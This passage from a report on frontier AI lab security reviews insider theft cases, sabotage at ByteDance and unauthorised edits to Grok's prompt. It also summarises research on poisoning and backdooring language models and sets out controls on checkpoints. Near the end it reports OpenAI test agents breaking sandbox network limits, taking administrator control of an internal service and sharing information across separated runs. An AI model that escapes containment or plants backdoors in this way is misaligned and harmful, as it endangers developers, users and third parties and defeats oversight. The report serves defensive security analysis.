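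How much harm Ding did is disputed. His lawyer told the jury that he never used the documents, passed them on or tried to sell them, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent* (2026). The judge called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble" in a ruling quoted in Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. These points favour a light sentence, but they are no reason for confidence in the controls, because a more careful thief might have gone unnoticed for much longer than the year and a half that Ding did.

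### The alleged recorder at OpenAI

On 30 September 2026, OpenAI staff found a hidden audio recorder in an executive conference room in San Francisco. US prosecutors allege that one of the company's engineers planted it. No court has tested the allegation.

According to the complaint, as summarised in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Employee Charged Over Hidden Recording Device* (2026), the engineer had worked at OpenAI since July 2025 and had no authority to enter the conference room where the device was found or join meetings there. Those meetings often covered proprietary research, product plans and the company's dealings with governments. OpenAI concluded that the device had been in place for about two days. ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026) reports that the room had no camera at the time, but other cameras in the building had recorded him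 near it about six times in September. OpenAI then added a camera to the room, which allegedly recorded him on 5 October checking the spot where the device had been. The complaint also alleges that he left a bag containing his identification and a second recorder elsewhere in the building.

Federal agents arrested him on 9 October. OpenAI fired him. It had recently dismissed three safety researchers in a separate dispute. He is charged with using, or trying to use, a device to intercept conversations, which carries up to five years in prison. He is not charged with espionage or stealing trade secrets. OpenAI said it had no indication that he had improperly accessed or taken weights, source code or customer data.

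His motive is unclear, and the complaint does not say what he meant to do with any recordings. Prosecutors arguing against his release cited his frequent contact with a member of the Saudi royal family, according to Al-Monitor's *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case* (2026). AsiaOne reports that the royal had tried to recruit him for a new AI venture in Saudi Arabia, and cites a court filing alleging that he used an internal AI tool to find out about executives' visits to the country.

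His lawyer called the allegations wholly out of character. The defence gave the court 46 letters of support, according to Slashdot's *More Details on Arrested Saudi OpenAI Employee* (2026). It also argued that his one-way ticket to Saudi Arabia was typical for him, since 96 of the 138 airline bookings in his email since 2021 were one-way. But the judge considered him a flight risk and ordered him held without bail on 19 October. He was free on bond by 25 November, according to Combs's *Saudi man suspected of spying on OpenAI released on bond* (2026).

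If the allegations are true, OpenAI found the recorder far faster than Google found the uploads, but two controls still failed. The engineer could enter a room he had no authority to use, so it apparently had no effective lock. An internal search tool also gave him information about executives' meetings that his job probably did not require. Better file permissions would not have protected a conversation, so the case lends some support to the former intelligence staff in RAND's 2026 study who wanted physical protection for rooms. Locks, cameras and regular searches for devices would be more useful than soundproofing, which would not stop a recorder inside the room.

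### An outsider in the staff forum

In early 2023, an outsider hacked into an online forum where OpenAI employees discussed the company's technology, which makes the breach a useful comparison with the insider cases. ITPro's *Hackers stole OpenAI product secrets in 2023 data breach*, which relays *New York Times* reporting, says the hacker took details about the design of OpenAI's systems. The hacker is not thought to have reached training data, algorithms, results or customer data.

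OpenAI told its staff and board about the hack in April 2023 but did not tell the public. It reasoned that the hacker had taken no customer or partner data and seemed to be a private individual without government ties. The story came out only in 2024, and OpenAI had not confirmed it when ITPro reported it. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI technical programme manager, objected that a state such as China could have broken into the same system just as easily.

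Vetting, offboarding and employment contracts have no effect on an intruder who takes over an employee's account. Dividing access into compartments does limit the intruder, who can normally reach only what that employee can. If a large part of the staff can read an internal forum, a hacker with one of their passwords can read the same material there as a disloyal engineer.

### Does security slow research too much?

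The five people who spoke to Reuters said that staff had raised security concerns with senior leaders and the board even before OpenAI launched ChatGPT in late 2022. Some came away believing that management cared more about keeping pace with competitors such as Google and Anthropic than about security. Will DePue, a researcher who left OpenAI in April 2026, later wrote that the leaders of AI companies "can't sacrifice velocity for security" in such a tense competition.

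OpenAI disputes that it neglected security. A spokesperson said that the company is one of the most targeted organisations in the world, invests heavily in protection against insiders, criminals and states, and has recently shown that its programme works. According to one of the five people, the executive Thibault Sottiaux moved a quarter of OpenAI's production engineers to security infrastructure in August, before anyone found the recorder. If that figure is right, the company diverted substantial engineering effort from other work.

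Restricting staff access can slow research and training. A researcher outside a compartment cannot reuse the method inside it or notice a mistake in it. On a cluster like the one Meta used for its largest Llama 3 model, an hour spent waiting for approval to see a fault report during training wastes about 16,000 chip-hours. A company that accepts these delays also loses ground to competitors that do not. AsiaOne also mentions that extra security might complicate the stock market listings that OpenAI and Anthropic are planning.

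Competition is also a reason for security, because a lead is worth less if a rival can take the know-how behind it. Suppose tighter controls would slow Heron's developer by 10%, about five weeks a year, and a serious theft of know-how would bring a rival 26 weeks closer. The controls would be worth the delay if they lowered the yearly chance of such a theft by at least about 20 percentage points. If they slowed the work by only 2%, a reduction of about 4 points would be enough. Nobody has published reliable values for these quantities, so people with different guesses can reasonably disagree about whether the controls are worthwhile.

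This calculation also leaves out harm to everyone else. If a criminal group steals a model with dangerous abilities, the developer loses some business while other people suffer the attacks. A company that weighs only its own losses will spend too little on security, even if it estimates every risk correctly. DePue's remark suggests a similar problem, in which each company may want better security but be unwilling to slow down first. A requirement that applied to all of them would remove much of the disadvantage of slowing down, although competitors in other countries might not be subject to it.

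Much of the disagreement is about compartments. Searching logs, cancelling old permissions and closing accounts promptly take up the time of security staff and managers but hardly interrupt researchers, so the need for speed is a poor argument against them. These controls would also have mattered most in the Ding case. The need for speed is a much better argument against strict compartments, which change how people do research every day. Compartments are easiest to justify for the few methods most valuable to a rival, and hardest to justify for ordinary engineering code.

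### What the cases have in common

| Case | What the person sought or took | Time until discovery | Sign that weights were involved | Nearest job change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ding, Google | Chip and data-centre documents | About 19 months after the first upload | None | Job talks near the start; resignation at the end |
| Recorder, OpenAI (alleged) | Executives' conversations | About two days | None, according to OpenAI | Reported approach from a new venture |
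| Staff forum, OpenAI | Discussions of the company's technology | Not public | None reported | None; the intruder was an outsider |

All three incidents concern know-how, and no public evidence connects any of them with weights. This fits the view that know-how is harder to guard than weights, but there are other possible explanations. Ding's job gave him a reason to open design documents, and he may have had no use for a model. Someone might also have copied weights without being noticed. Three incidents at two companies are too few to show which explanation is right.

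None of the cases has a known link to a transition in a model's lifecycle. Ding copied files over more than eleven months of ordinary work, and the files described machines that Google used for many models. On this evidence, long periods of routine access deserve at least as much attention as the moments when a model moves or gains new users.

Changes in a person's career look more relevant. Ding's uploads began around the time a start-up was trying to recruit him, and a new venture had reportedly approached the OpenAI engineer. Checks on Ding's last day would have come too late, because his main series of uploads had ended almost eight months before he resigned.

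Watching for outside job offers would catch such people earlier, but most of the employees it flagged would be innocent. If 200 of the 1,000 employees at Heron's developer heard from another employer in a year and one of them planned to steal something, the other 199 would be wrongly under suspicion. Suspending their access would be unfair and would disrupt the work. Routinely searching everyone's file transfers would be fairer and would not depend on employees disclosing their plans, which Ding never did.

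## Tampering with a model in its final training stages

An engineer with access to Heron's training run could alter the model instead of copying it. Some tampering makes a model noticeably worse. A backdoor is harder to notice because the model behaves normally until a particular cue, called a trigger, appears in its input. For example, a coding assistant with a backdoor might work well for months, then run a harmful command when its input includes a certain phrase.

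### Why the last stages are exposed

Heron might be pretrained on trillions of tokens and then learn what to refuse from a hundred thousand examples. Someone who wants to change its refusals therefore needs to alter only that small dataset, or the program that scores its answers during reinforcement learning.

Much of this material comes from outside the company. Developers often get fine-tuning data from contractors. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando et al., 2025) notes that an adversary could infiltrate these contractors, though few researchers have studied how practical that would be. Attackers can also break into suppliers' systems, as happened to the training-data company Mercor. A developer that starts from someone else's model also depends on whoever supplied it. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu et al., 2026) warns that both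 poisoned datasets and poisoned checkpoints can lead coding agents to run malicious code.

Late changes also get the least testing. If someone alters Heron early in pretraining, staff have months to notice odd behaviour, but outside testers may have only a few days with a version altered in the last week of post-training, or may already have finished testing an earlier one.

### Sabotage at ByteDance and unapproved changes to Grok

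In October 2024 ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese owner, confirmed that it had dismissed an intern for disrupting its AI training. Its statement, quoted by Futurism, said the intern had "maliciously interfered with the model training tasks" of a research project in its commercial technology team. The company said its commercial products and large models were unaffected. Wu (2024) relays Chinese press reports that the intern was frustrated with how the team allocated resources, and that ByteDance's machine-learning engineers could not find out why training was going badly.

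The size of the loss is disputed. The BBC's *TikTok owner sacks intern for sabotaging AI project* reports that ByteDance denied reports of more than $10 million in damage to a system with thousands of chips. ByteDance then sued the former intern for 8 million yuan (about $1.1 million) and a public apology. According to TechNode (2024), the company alleges tampering in June and July 2024, and the former intern has repeatedly denied involvement. No ruling appears to be public.

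If ByteDance's account is right, a junior staff member could change something that other people's training runs depended on, and no review stopped him. The engineers could see that results were poor but not that someone had caused the problem. Training runs often go wrong for innocent reasons (Meta had 419 failures on one model), so engineers can mistake sabotage for an ordinary fault.

Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, shows the same weakness after release. On 14 May 2025 it began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions on the social network X, including one about a baseball player's salary. xAI said that at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time that day, someone had changed Grok's standing instructions without authorisation, directing it to give a specific response on a political topic. "Our existing code review process for prompt changes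 was circumvented in this incident," the company wrote, as quoted in Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025). The behaviour stopped within a few hours, but xAI took more than a day to explain it, according to Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI*.

The May incident was the second of its kind in about three months. In February, Grok had briefly censored sources that accused Musk and President Trump of spreading misinformation. xAI co-founder Igor Babuschkin blamed an employee who had made an unapproved change to Grok's instructions, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*. After the May incident, xAI promised to add checks on employees' changes, have a team monitor Grok's answers around the clock, and publish the instructions on GitHub. Publication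 lets outsiders read the approved instructions, but they cannot confirm that the running chatbot uses them.

Both failures concern change control, which requires a second person's approval and a record before anyone alters a shared system. Each edit to a released model's instructions is a small transition because it can change the model's safeguards, and a company may make many such edits in a year. The national deterrence strategy that Gekker and colleagues call for would probably have done nothing about an unhappy intern or an employee who skipped a review.

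Grok's users noticed the change because it surfaced in ordinary conversations. They would have had much less chance of noticing a backdoor.

### How much poisoned data a backdoor takes

Most research on tampering concerns data poisoning, in which an attacker slips harmful examples into the training data. Researchers used to assume the attacker had to poison a fixed share of the data, such as 0.1%. In a training set of 260 billion tokens, that would be 260 million tokens, or about 155,000 documents of the length used by Souly and colleagues. Larger models train on more text, so they seemed harder to poison.

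Souly and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and other institutions tested this assumption by training 72 models from scratch. The models had between 600 million and 13 billion weights, and the fairly harmless backdoor made them produce gibberish. At every size, 250 poisoned documents were enough to implant it, while 100 were not. For the largest model, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text.

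The team found the same pattern in fine-tuning, which is closer to the final stages of a real model's training. The backdoor made models comply with harmful requests when the trigger was present, and they kept refusing when it was absent. Success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, even when the researchers raised the amount of clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000. A developer therefore cannot count on a large, mostly clean dataset to dilute a few hundred bad examples.

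These experiments left open whether a backdoor planted in pretraining survives realistic post-training. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested this on models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights. The researchers poisoned 0.1% of the pretraining text, then used only clean data to train each model as an agent that operates a computer. The backdoor made the agent issue a command that would run an attacker's program on the user's machine. The researchers tried each test request 32 times and counted the attack as successful if the agent issued the command at least once. With the more effective of two triggers, the attack succeeded on 13.1% of requests for the smallest model, 51.9% for the middle one and 92.7% for the largest. With the other trigger, it succeeded on only 10.5% of requests for the largest model.

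The safety training in this pipeline did not remove the backdoor. Souly and colleagues call the evidence on persistence inconclusive. They cite a 2024 study by Hubinger and colleagues in which deliberately implanted backdoors were more likely to persist in larger models. In one of Souly and colleagues' own experiments, however, further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor.

The two numbers come from different tasks. The team that used 250 documents trained models to produce gibberish and tested them before any post-training. The 92.7% success rate was for a specific action that survived post-training, and that attack used poisoned data equivalent to roughly 500,000 documents. When Hu and colleagues cut this to 2,500 documents, using the weaker trigger and a single training run, the success rate fell to 1.4%. An attacker with a few hundred web pages may therefore be able to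 plant a crude backdoor, but there is no evidence yet that so few pages can reliably plant a dangerous one that survives post-training.

### From small models to frontier ones

The K2-Horizon model is about 29 times the size of the largest model that Souly and colleagues trained and 95 times the size of the largest in the 2026 study. The trends in both studies give little reason to think that size protects a model. The number of documents needed stayed roughly constant up to 13 billion weights, and persistence rose steadily up to 4 billion. Hu and colleagues expect frontier models to be at least as vulnerable, but say that confirming this would take far more computing power than they had.

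Frontier training also differs from these experiments in ways that could help the defender. Many developers now add a middle phase that concentrates on high-quality text, and nobody knows how well a backdoor survives it. Frontier post-training is probably also longer and more varied. Fine-tuning experiments on OpenAI's older GPT-3.5 Turbo come closest to a test on a commercial system, and in them the number of poisoned examples again mattered more than their share of the data.

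A frontier developer has good reason to plan as if its models were vulnerable, because proof would require an experiment that costs as much as a frontier model. But 250 documents and 92.7% are not estimates for Heron, whose real figures could be higher or lower and would depend on the behaviour the attacker wanted.

### Controls on data, code and checkpoints

Suppose Heron's developer wants to be confident that the model it releases is the one it meant to train. It first records each data batch's supplier, date, any later changes, and digital fingerprint, a short code that is calculated from a file and changes if anyone alters the file. If a supplier reports a break-in, the developer can find that supplier's examples and every checkpoint trained on them.

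An accurate record does not reveal poison that was already in a batch when it arrived. The developer can screen the contents, but a filter would have to catch nearly all of the poison. If 250 documents were enough and an attacker had planted 10,000, the filter would have to remove more than 97.5% of them. A dataset that passes inspection by itself can also become harmful when mixed with another. In *Diluting Poisoned Fine-Tuning Data Can Strengthen Its Effect*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a small model on poisoned examples alone, and it gave harmful or otherwise misaligned answers about 7% of the time, roughly as often as before. When they mixed in clean examples, the rate under a particular instruction rose to 16%. The developer therefore also has to test models trained on the mixture.

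The next control is code review, in which a second engineer approves every change to the training software, the data mixture, the scoring programs and the standing instructions. The system should refuse to run anything without that approval, because a rule that staff can bypass gives little protection, as xAI found. Review still fails if the second engineer misses the problem or is involved in the tampering, and it does not cover direct changes to stored data or weights.

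Engineers can make a training run reproducible by recording the exact code, data order, software versions and random numbers. They can then repeat the training from one checkpoint and check whether it produces the next. At ByteDance, a repeat on clean machines might have shown whether the team's method was at fault or someone had tampered with the run. Repeating everything would double the cost of training, but if Heron's developer repeats a randomly chosen 5%, it has only about a 5% chance of catching a single brief alteration. Exact matches are also hard to get, because thousands of chips working in parallel introduce small rounding differences and the timing of reinforcement learning varies from run to run. Even an exact match wouldn't rule out poisoned data, because a repeat with the same data would reproduce the backdoor.

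Comparing successive checkpoints can catch changes to the weights. In November 2026 Microsoft researchers showed that a very small edit to a model's stored weights could give an agent a backdoor without retraining (Pogorelec, *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents*, 2026). The altered model behaved normally in standard safety evaluations. Microsoft has not seen attackers use the technique, which requires the ability to change the stored weights, for example through a compromised account or storage system. Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) reports that frontier AI agents can find such edits.

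Microsoft recommends comparing every checkpoint with the model it supposedly came from, before deployment and after each update. Ordinary fine-tuning changes weights broadly, whereas the edits in this research were large and concentrated in a few places. The developer has to store reference copies under separate control so that an attacker cannot alter both models. Microsoft's Dimitris Papailiopoulos cautioned that "no scan can prove beyond any doubt that a model is safe". The comparison could miss a backdoor learned from poisoned data, which may well be spread through the weights like anything else the model learns.

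The weights should not change between the end of training and release, so the check should be simpler. A matching fingerprint is enough, and model signing lets outside recipients run the same check. Compression changes the whole file, so the fingerprints will no longer match, but the developer can repeat the compression from its trusted original and compare the two results.

The last control is a fresh audit of the exact version that customers will get, including its compressed weights, instructions and filters. This would catch a model that no longer refuses requests it should, a wrong set of instructions or a late change that made the model visibly worse. It is much weaker against backdoors. On one set of ordinary requests, the poisoned agents in the 2026 study never issued the malicious command. After pretraining, the largest poisoned models also scored 58.5% on general ability tests,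 against 58.3% for a clean model. *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning* (2026) describes a hidden conditional behaviour in Qwen and Gemma models that escaped both data screening and audits of the finished model. One scan flagged the altered model, but only through a side effect that did not reveal what the trigger would do.

An audit also goes out of date at the next change. Nobody could repeat a two-week audit for every edit to Heron's instructions, but the developer could run a short set of automated tests each time and block the edit if the answers changed unexpectedly. Such tests might have caught the Grok change, which affected replies to unrelated questions.

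A backdoor could get past all of these controls, so Microsoft, like Hu and colleagues, recommends limiting what a deployed agent can do. The agent should have only the permissions it needs, run its code in an isolated environment and ask a person before taking high-impact actions. These limits would stop many harmful commands, whatever their cause, though a busy user may approve one that looks routine.

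## Storing and moving checkpoints

Heron's developer has to copy its checkpoints out of the training cluster so that staff can test the model and customers can use it. Each copy needs as much protection as the original. Suppose a Heron checkpoint takes up 2 terabytes, the size of a trillion weights at two bytes each.

### From the training cluster to the customer

The training software writes the checkpoint to fast storage beside the chips. Another program copies it to cheaper long-term storage, perhaps in a different building. The test team then loads a promising checkpoint onto its own machines. After the tests, production engineers send the chosen version to the machines that serve customers. Cloud companies own some of these machines.

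| Copy | New holder | Controls that should travel with it |
|---|---|---|
| Training cluster | Infrastructure engineers | Encryption, with the key in a separate system; a fingerprint of the file |
| Long-term storage | Storage administrators, and a cloud company if the developer rents the storage | The same encryption; a deletion date |
| Test system | The test team | Two-party authorisation to open the file; an interface for everyone else; an egress limit |
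| Developer's serving machines | Production engineers | A fingerprint check on arrival; an egress limit; confidential computing |
| Cloud partner's serving machines | The partner's administrators and data-centre staff | The same controls as on the developer's machines, and a contract that lets the developer inspect them |

Encryption stays with a file when it is copied, but most other controls are settings of a particular system. An access list applies to one storage service and an egress limit to one network, so an engineer who copies Heron to a new place has to set them up again. A copy made for a single urgent test may never get these controls, and it may remain after the test if nobody is responsible for deleting it.

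Several outside companies can hold copies of a widely used model at once. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists Claude models on cloud services from Amazon, Google and Microsoft as well as on Anthropic's own service. Versions for national security work ran in Amazon's Secret and Top Secret clouds. All users there needed a security clearance, but as of February 2026 Anthropic did not monitor their use. A copy can therefore be hard to steal even though its developer does not see how people use it.

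Amazon, Google and Microsoft also develop AI models, so the company that guards a copy of a model may compete with the company that made it. Anthropic tries to manage this by requiring partners to match its own controls, according to its *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025). These controls include code review by more than one person, separation from other systems, protection against insiders, audit logs and approval before anyone gets access.

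That document, from May 2025, was the first public account of several of the controls described below. AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) is Anthropic's grade of safeguards, distinct from RAND's SL3. Anthropic first applied it to Claude Opus 4, because the company could not rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic scientific training to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The security safeguards consisted of more than 100 new controls, and 5.2% of the company's employees worked in security or related roles.

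### Encryption and deletion

The developer should keep the key to an encrypted checkpoint in a separate system with different administrators, so that someone who steals a disk or breaks into the storage can't read the checkpoint. But chips normally have to decrypt weights before they can compute with them, so any machine that runs the model needs the key. Encryption therefore protects a checkpoint in storage or in transit, but not from a person or program with permission to request the key.

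Keeping fewer checkpoints also reduces the risk. If Heron's developer kept 68 of them, as the K2 Team did for its largest model, it would have 136 terabytes to guard. It could delete most of these, but engineers may want to average several checkpoints later, and investigators who suspect tampering need older versions for comparison. A reasonable compromise is to give each checkpoint a deletion date when saving it, and to keep a few reference copies under separate control.

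Staff can only delete the copies they know about. If each checkpoint has its own encryption key, the developer can destroy a checkpoint's key to make all its encrypted copies unreadable, including any in forgotten backups. This does not affect copies that someone has already decrypted.

### Who may open the file

Anthropic's ASL-3 controls include two-party authorisation for access to the weights. An employee who needs access must log in with a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval at the time of the request. Access expires after a limited period. A thief who takes over one employee's account is therefore less likely to reach the weights, and the security team can examine each request.

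The second person may approve requests out of habit, especially if dozens arrive every day. Two employees could also plan a theft together, which is harder if the system, rather than the requester, picks the approver. Automated access is a bigger gap. The serving software reads Heron's weights whenever a machine starts, so an engineer who can change that software might not need to ask for the weights at all. To address this, Anthropic added extra reviews for some changes to the code that handles weights and security systems, and required a cryptographic signature on every change.

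Anthropic excluded "sophisticated insiders" from the standard's scope, defining them as people who have standing access to systems that process weights or can request temporary access. This definition includes the employees who use the approval system. Two-party authorisation presumably makes theft harder for them too, but Anthropic did not claim to be well protected against them. It also excluded state-backed groups that specifically target the company. In its announcement, Anthropic said it would keep improving its defences against more sophisticated insiders.

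Most employees never need to open a checkpoint file and can use a narrow software interface. Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026), an archive of its security and safety targets, shows that in February 2026 the company considered a trial in which even internal research and training would use interfaces rather than raw weights. It was one of several candidate projects, and Anthropic chose two others.

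Such a trial would test how much of the work requires the file. Researchers who study a model's internal workings need far more than its answers, and so do engineers who adapt it to a new chip. Each function the developer adds for them reveals more about the weights. An interface with only the basic functions is safer, though it does not prevent misuse or distillation.

### Egress limits

A model's size helps the defender if data can leave the network only slowly. Heron's 2,000 gigabytes could leave in about 27 minutes over an ordinary data-centre connection of 10 gigabits per second. If the developer caps outgoing data at 20 gigabytes a day, the same transfer would take 100 days.

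A cap only delays a thief, so it helps only if someone is looking for the theft. Suppose the security team has a 2% chance of noticing the theft on any given day. The chance of catching it is then about 18% over 10 days and about 87% over 100 days. Google took about 19 months to find Linwei Ding's first uploads, more than five times as long as it would take to copy Heron out under this cap.

In *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) shrank a small model about 16-fold with little loss of ability. The same compression would cut Heron's 100 days to about six, so the cap also needs a wide margin.

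The cap must be high enough to let customers' traffic through. If each customer receives 5,000 words a day, or roughly 30 kilobytes, 20 gigabytes a day is enough for about 670,000 people. With 50 million customers, the service would send out 1,500 gigabytes a day, three-quarters of Heron's size, and pictures or video would add far more. A cap on the total would then give little protection by itself, so the developer would also have to check what kind of data was leaving. Egress limits therefore suit storage and test systems, which need to send out very little, better than a popular public service.

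The cap also slows the developer's own transfers. Sending Heron to a cloud partner would take 100 days too, so someone has to grant an exception, which loosens the cap for the file the cap is meant to protect. This is the clearest case so far of a transition weakening a control. The exception should require two people's approval, name a single destination, cover no more than the size of the file and expire when the transfer ends. Moving the file on a physical drive avoids the exception but also bypasses the cap, so the drive needs encryption and a record of who has it at each point.

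In 2025, Anthropic described its egress limits as preliminary and more experimental than its other controls. It said that building them had already forced it to learn how data left its systems. The company expected to tighten the limits until theft would be very difficult even for an attacker who had broken deep into its network, and thought it might eventually have to keep weights on isolated networks. It also said it still had to reduce exceptions to its controls.

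### From limits to isolation

Anthropic's view of isolation shifted during 2026. In May, Anthropic (2026) wrote in its *Frontier Safety Roadmap* that, after early discussions, it doubted isolated networks were feasible within one to two years. By 19 October it had built prototypes of its main workflows under extreme security and run real tasks in them to see how much the security would reduce productivity. It planned to move some of the systems that run its models into isolated environments "in the near future".

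That is a quick change in five months, but it is still a plan. Anthropic has not said how strict the isolation will be, and a system that serves customers needs at least a narrow connection to the outside. Anthropic also put most of its effort into the computing environment and less into physical security. In October it added goals for the physical security of data centres, which matters more as the company builds its own.

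Anthropic has also built a prototype to detect tampering after a checkpoint reaches a serving machine. A fingerprint shows that the right file arrived, but not that the machine is still using it a month later. The prototype checks whether a model's answers come from a specific set of weights. It is meant to detect a substitute model and would not stop anyone from copying the real one. While building it, Anthropic began signing all text passed between its internal systems, which exposed one very rare, harmless fault.

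### Protecting weights while a model is running

*CloakLM* identifies unchanging weights and rented machines as the risks of serving a model. Because the weights don't change, an intruder can copy the file in parts over several visits, whereas parts copied on different days of training would belong to different versions of the model. Rented machines also help a thief because the developer controls the software but not the surrounding hardware, the network or other customers' machines nearby.

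The CloakLM software rearranges the weights in a chip's memory, so that someone who copies the raw memory from outside gets disordered fragments. In the researchers' tests, an attacker could reconstruct up to 11 gigabytes of an unprotected model in about eight hours. With the protection on, reconstructing even 64 megabytes was not feasible in that time. The researchers measured no slowdown while the models were running, but loading took about 1.1 seconds longer per gigabyte. At that rate, a 758-gigabyte model would take about 14 minutes longer to start.

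These tests used models with at most 30 billion weights, far smaller than a frontier model. The method also assumes that nobody has compromised the serving machine's software. Its stated aim is to make theft more expensive, which is a weaker goal than keeping the weights secret.

Confidential computing is meant to shut out even the machine's operator. Before the developer sends the key to Heron's weights, the hardware produces a signed statement of what software it has loaded, a step called attestation. The developer's key system releases the key only if the statement matches an approved version. A cloud partner could then run Heron without being able to read its weights.

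Two sets of measurements from 2026 suggest that speed is no longer a decisive objection to confidential computing, at least for serving models. In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) compared the same machine with and without the protection, using up to eight of Nvidia's B200 chips. The protected machine produced about 1–3% less text in a given time with well-chosen settings, and 30–40% less with standard software. Both researchers work for Confidential.ai, a company in this field, so they have an interest in reporting a small loss, though they also published the larger one.

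Wang, Waqas and Smith (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*, found a larger performance loss on a single previous-generation Nvidia chip. Users waited 22% longer for the first word from a 7-billion-weight model and 28% longer from a 30-billion-weight model. Total output fell by 15% and 17.5% respectively, so an operator would need roughly 18% and 21% more capacity to do the same work. Wang and colleagues advise similar services to plan for 15–25% extra capacity at first.

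The two teams used different chips, models and software, so no single difference explains the gap. The range within Asad and Grunseid's results suggests that tuning accounts for much of it. Neither team tested whether the protection works. Wang and colleagues switched off Secure Boot, which checks a machine's software as it starts, so their figures do not describe a fully secured service.

Protection slows training more, because the chips constantly exchange data that the hardware has to encrypt. Asad and Grunseid measured a loss of 10–13% on eight chips. At that rate, a 90-day training run would take roughly 9 to 13 days longer, though nobody knows whether the figure holds for tens of thousands of chips. In 2026, Anthropic considered but did not choose a project to study whether confidential computing could cover all research and development.

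*CloakLM* notes that the protection does not cover ordinary network links between racks of machines, and that one unprotected machine in a group is enough to break the chain of protection. Sources also disagree about whether the weights are encrypted in the chip's own memory. Asad and Grunseid say they are, whereas *CloakLM* says anyone who gets past the access controls can read them, because encrypting them would slow the chip too much. If *CloakLM* is right, someone with physical access to the chip has a better chance of reading the weights than the word "confidential" suggests.

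### What the hardware flaws mean for trust

Attestation is only as reliable as the secret the hardware uses to sign its statements. Researchers at Purdue University and the Georgia Institute of Technology showed that an attacker with physical access could extract such secrets from Intel and AMD systems and then also compromise Nvidia's confidential computing, SecurityWeek reported. With an extracted secret, a machine might pass the developer's check, receive the key to Heron and run the model without protection.

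The researchers called the attack TEE.fail. It requires only cheap equipment, and neither Intel nor AMD plans to fix it, according to SC Media. Both companies have published advisories.

The need for physical access strongly limits a criminal in another country, but the cloud partner's staff have that access every day. Keeping the operator out is the main reason to use confidential computing on someone else's machines. Heron's developer can rely on confidential computing more against remote intruders and other customers than against a determined technician in the data centre. Guards, cameras, locked racks and two-person rules for repairs are still necessary.

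*Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes how researchers used software alone, without physical access, to extract a secret at the root of attestation on Milan, an older generation of AMD server chips. A Milan machine could prove that it had the latest updates and still be insecure. The developer can respond by refusing to release keys to Milan chips, as long as it keeps its list of trusted hardware up to date and its partners have enough newer machines.

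Confidential computing is still useful despite these flaws, since a thief who has to get into a guarded building or find one of the affected chips faces more obstacles than one who only needs an administrator's password. Because of them, though, a valid attestation should be only one condition for releasing the key, alongside a known location, an expected request and a contract with the machine's operator.

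### Has anyone taken a checkpoint in transit?

In no publicly known incident was a frontier checkpoint taken while it was moving between systems. The known losses involved stored copies. Early recipients leaked models from Meta and Mistral, and intruders accessed incomplete weights at the hosting company Fireworks AI.

Secrecy could explain the lack of cases, as with other thefts by states, but so could the difficulty of stealing weights in transit. Encrypting files sent between data centres is a mature and cheap practice, and the transfer is short. Heron might spend half an hour on the network and then a year on the partner's machines, where the weights must be decrypted for the chips to use them and more people can reach them.

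## Testing inside the lab with safeguards switched off

Heron's developer cannot choose the right safeguards until it knows what Heron can do without them. If a tester asks Heron to break into a practice computer and Heron refuses, the tester still does not know whether Heron could have succeeded. A customer who got around the filters, or a thief who trained the refusals out of a stolen copy, would have the model's full ability. Labs therefore do reduced-safeguard testing, in which they weaken a model's refusals or filters to measure the most it can do.

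Labs vary in how much they switch off. OpenAI (2026) disclosed that the models in its July 2026 incident were less likely to refuse hacking requests and ran without the filters that normally block such work. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes similar tests without filters or the usual monitoring, although those models kept their safety training.

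### A boundary in two directions

Many of these tests use agents that run commands in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer that is supposed to keep the agents away from real systems.

The test system's boundary has to keep intruders out, because anyone who got in could use or copy a version of Heron that refuses very little. It also has to confine Heron's actions to the test system, because an agent that got out could attack third parties from the developer's own machines. Companies have long defended their networks against intruders, but containing an agent is a newer task, and it gets harder as models get better at hacking.

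A connection that lets an agent reach the internet may also let data out or an intruder in. During OpenAI's incident, agents changed network settings in a way that potentially exposed part of the company's internal systems to internet traffic.

### From the first signs to disclosure

In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring the hacking skills of GPT-5.6 Sol and of a research model that only a few of the company's staff used. The test, ExploitGym, has 898 tasks in which an agent must find and exploit a weakness in software. The test machines had no direct internet access, but they could reach an internal service that supplied them with software, and that service could reach the internet.

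According to OpenAI's technical report of 26 August, the first signs appeared in May, during training. On 8 May an agent that needed a file it could not reach tried to get past the network restrictions and failed. By 26 May other agents had succeeded, and agents that OpenAI meant to keep apart were exchanging information. An internal team noticed both problems around that time, but the leaders who handled the later alerts did not recognise their significance.

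On 26 June, agents gained administrator control of the shared software service. The next day, a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity inside the research network. The staff on call traced it to an ExploitGym test and advised that the test did not need to stop.

The agents' activity then grew so heavy that the service failed on 4 July. After another alert the next day, responders discovered the administrator-level break-in. They took the service offline, cancelled the agents' credentials, blocked the flaw they had found and rebuilt the service. OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity tests on 7 July.

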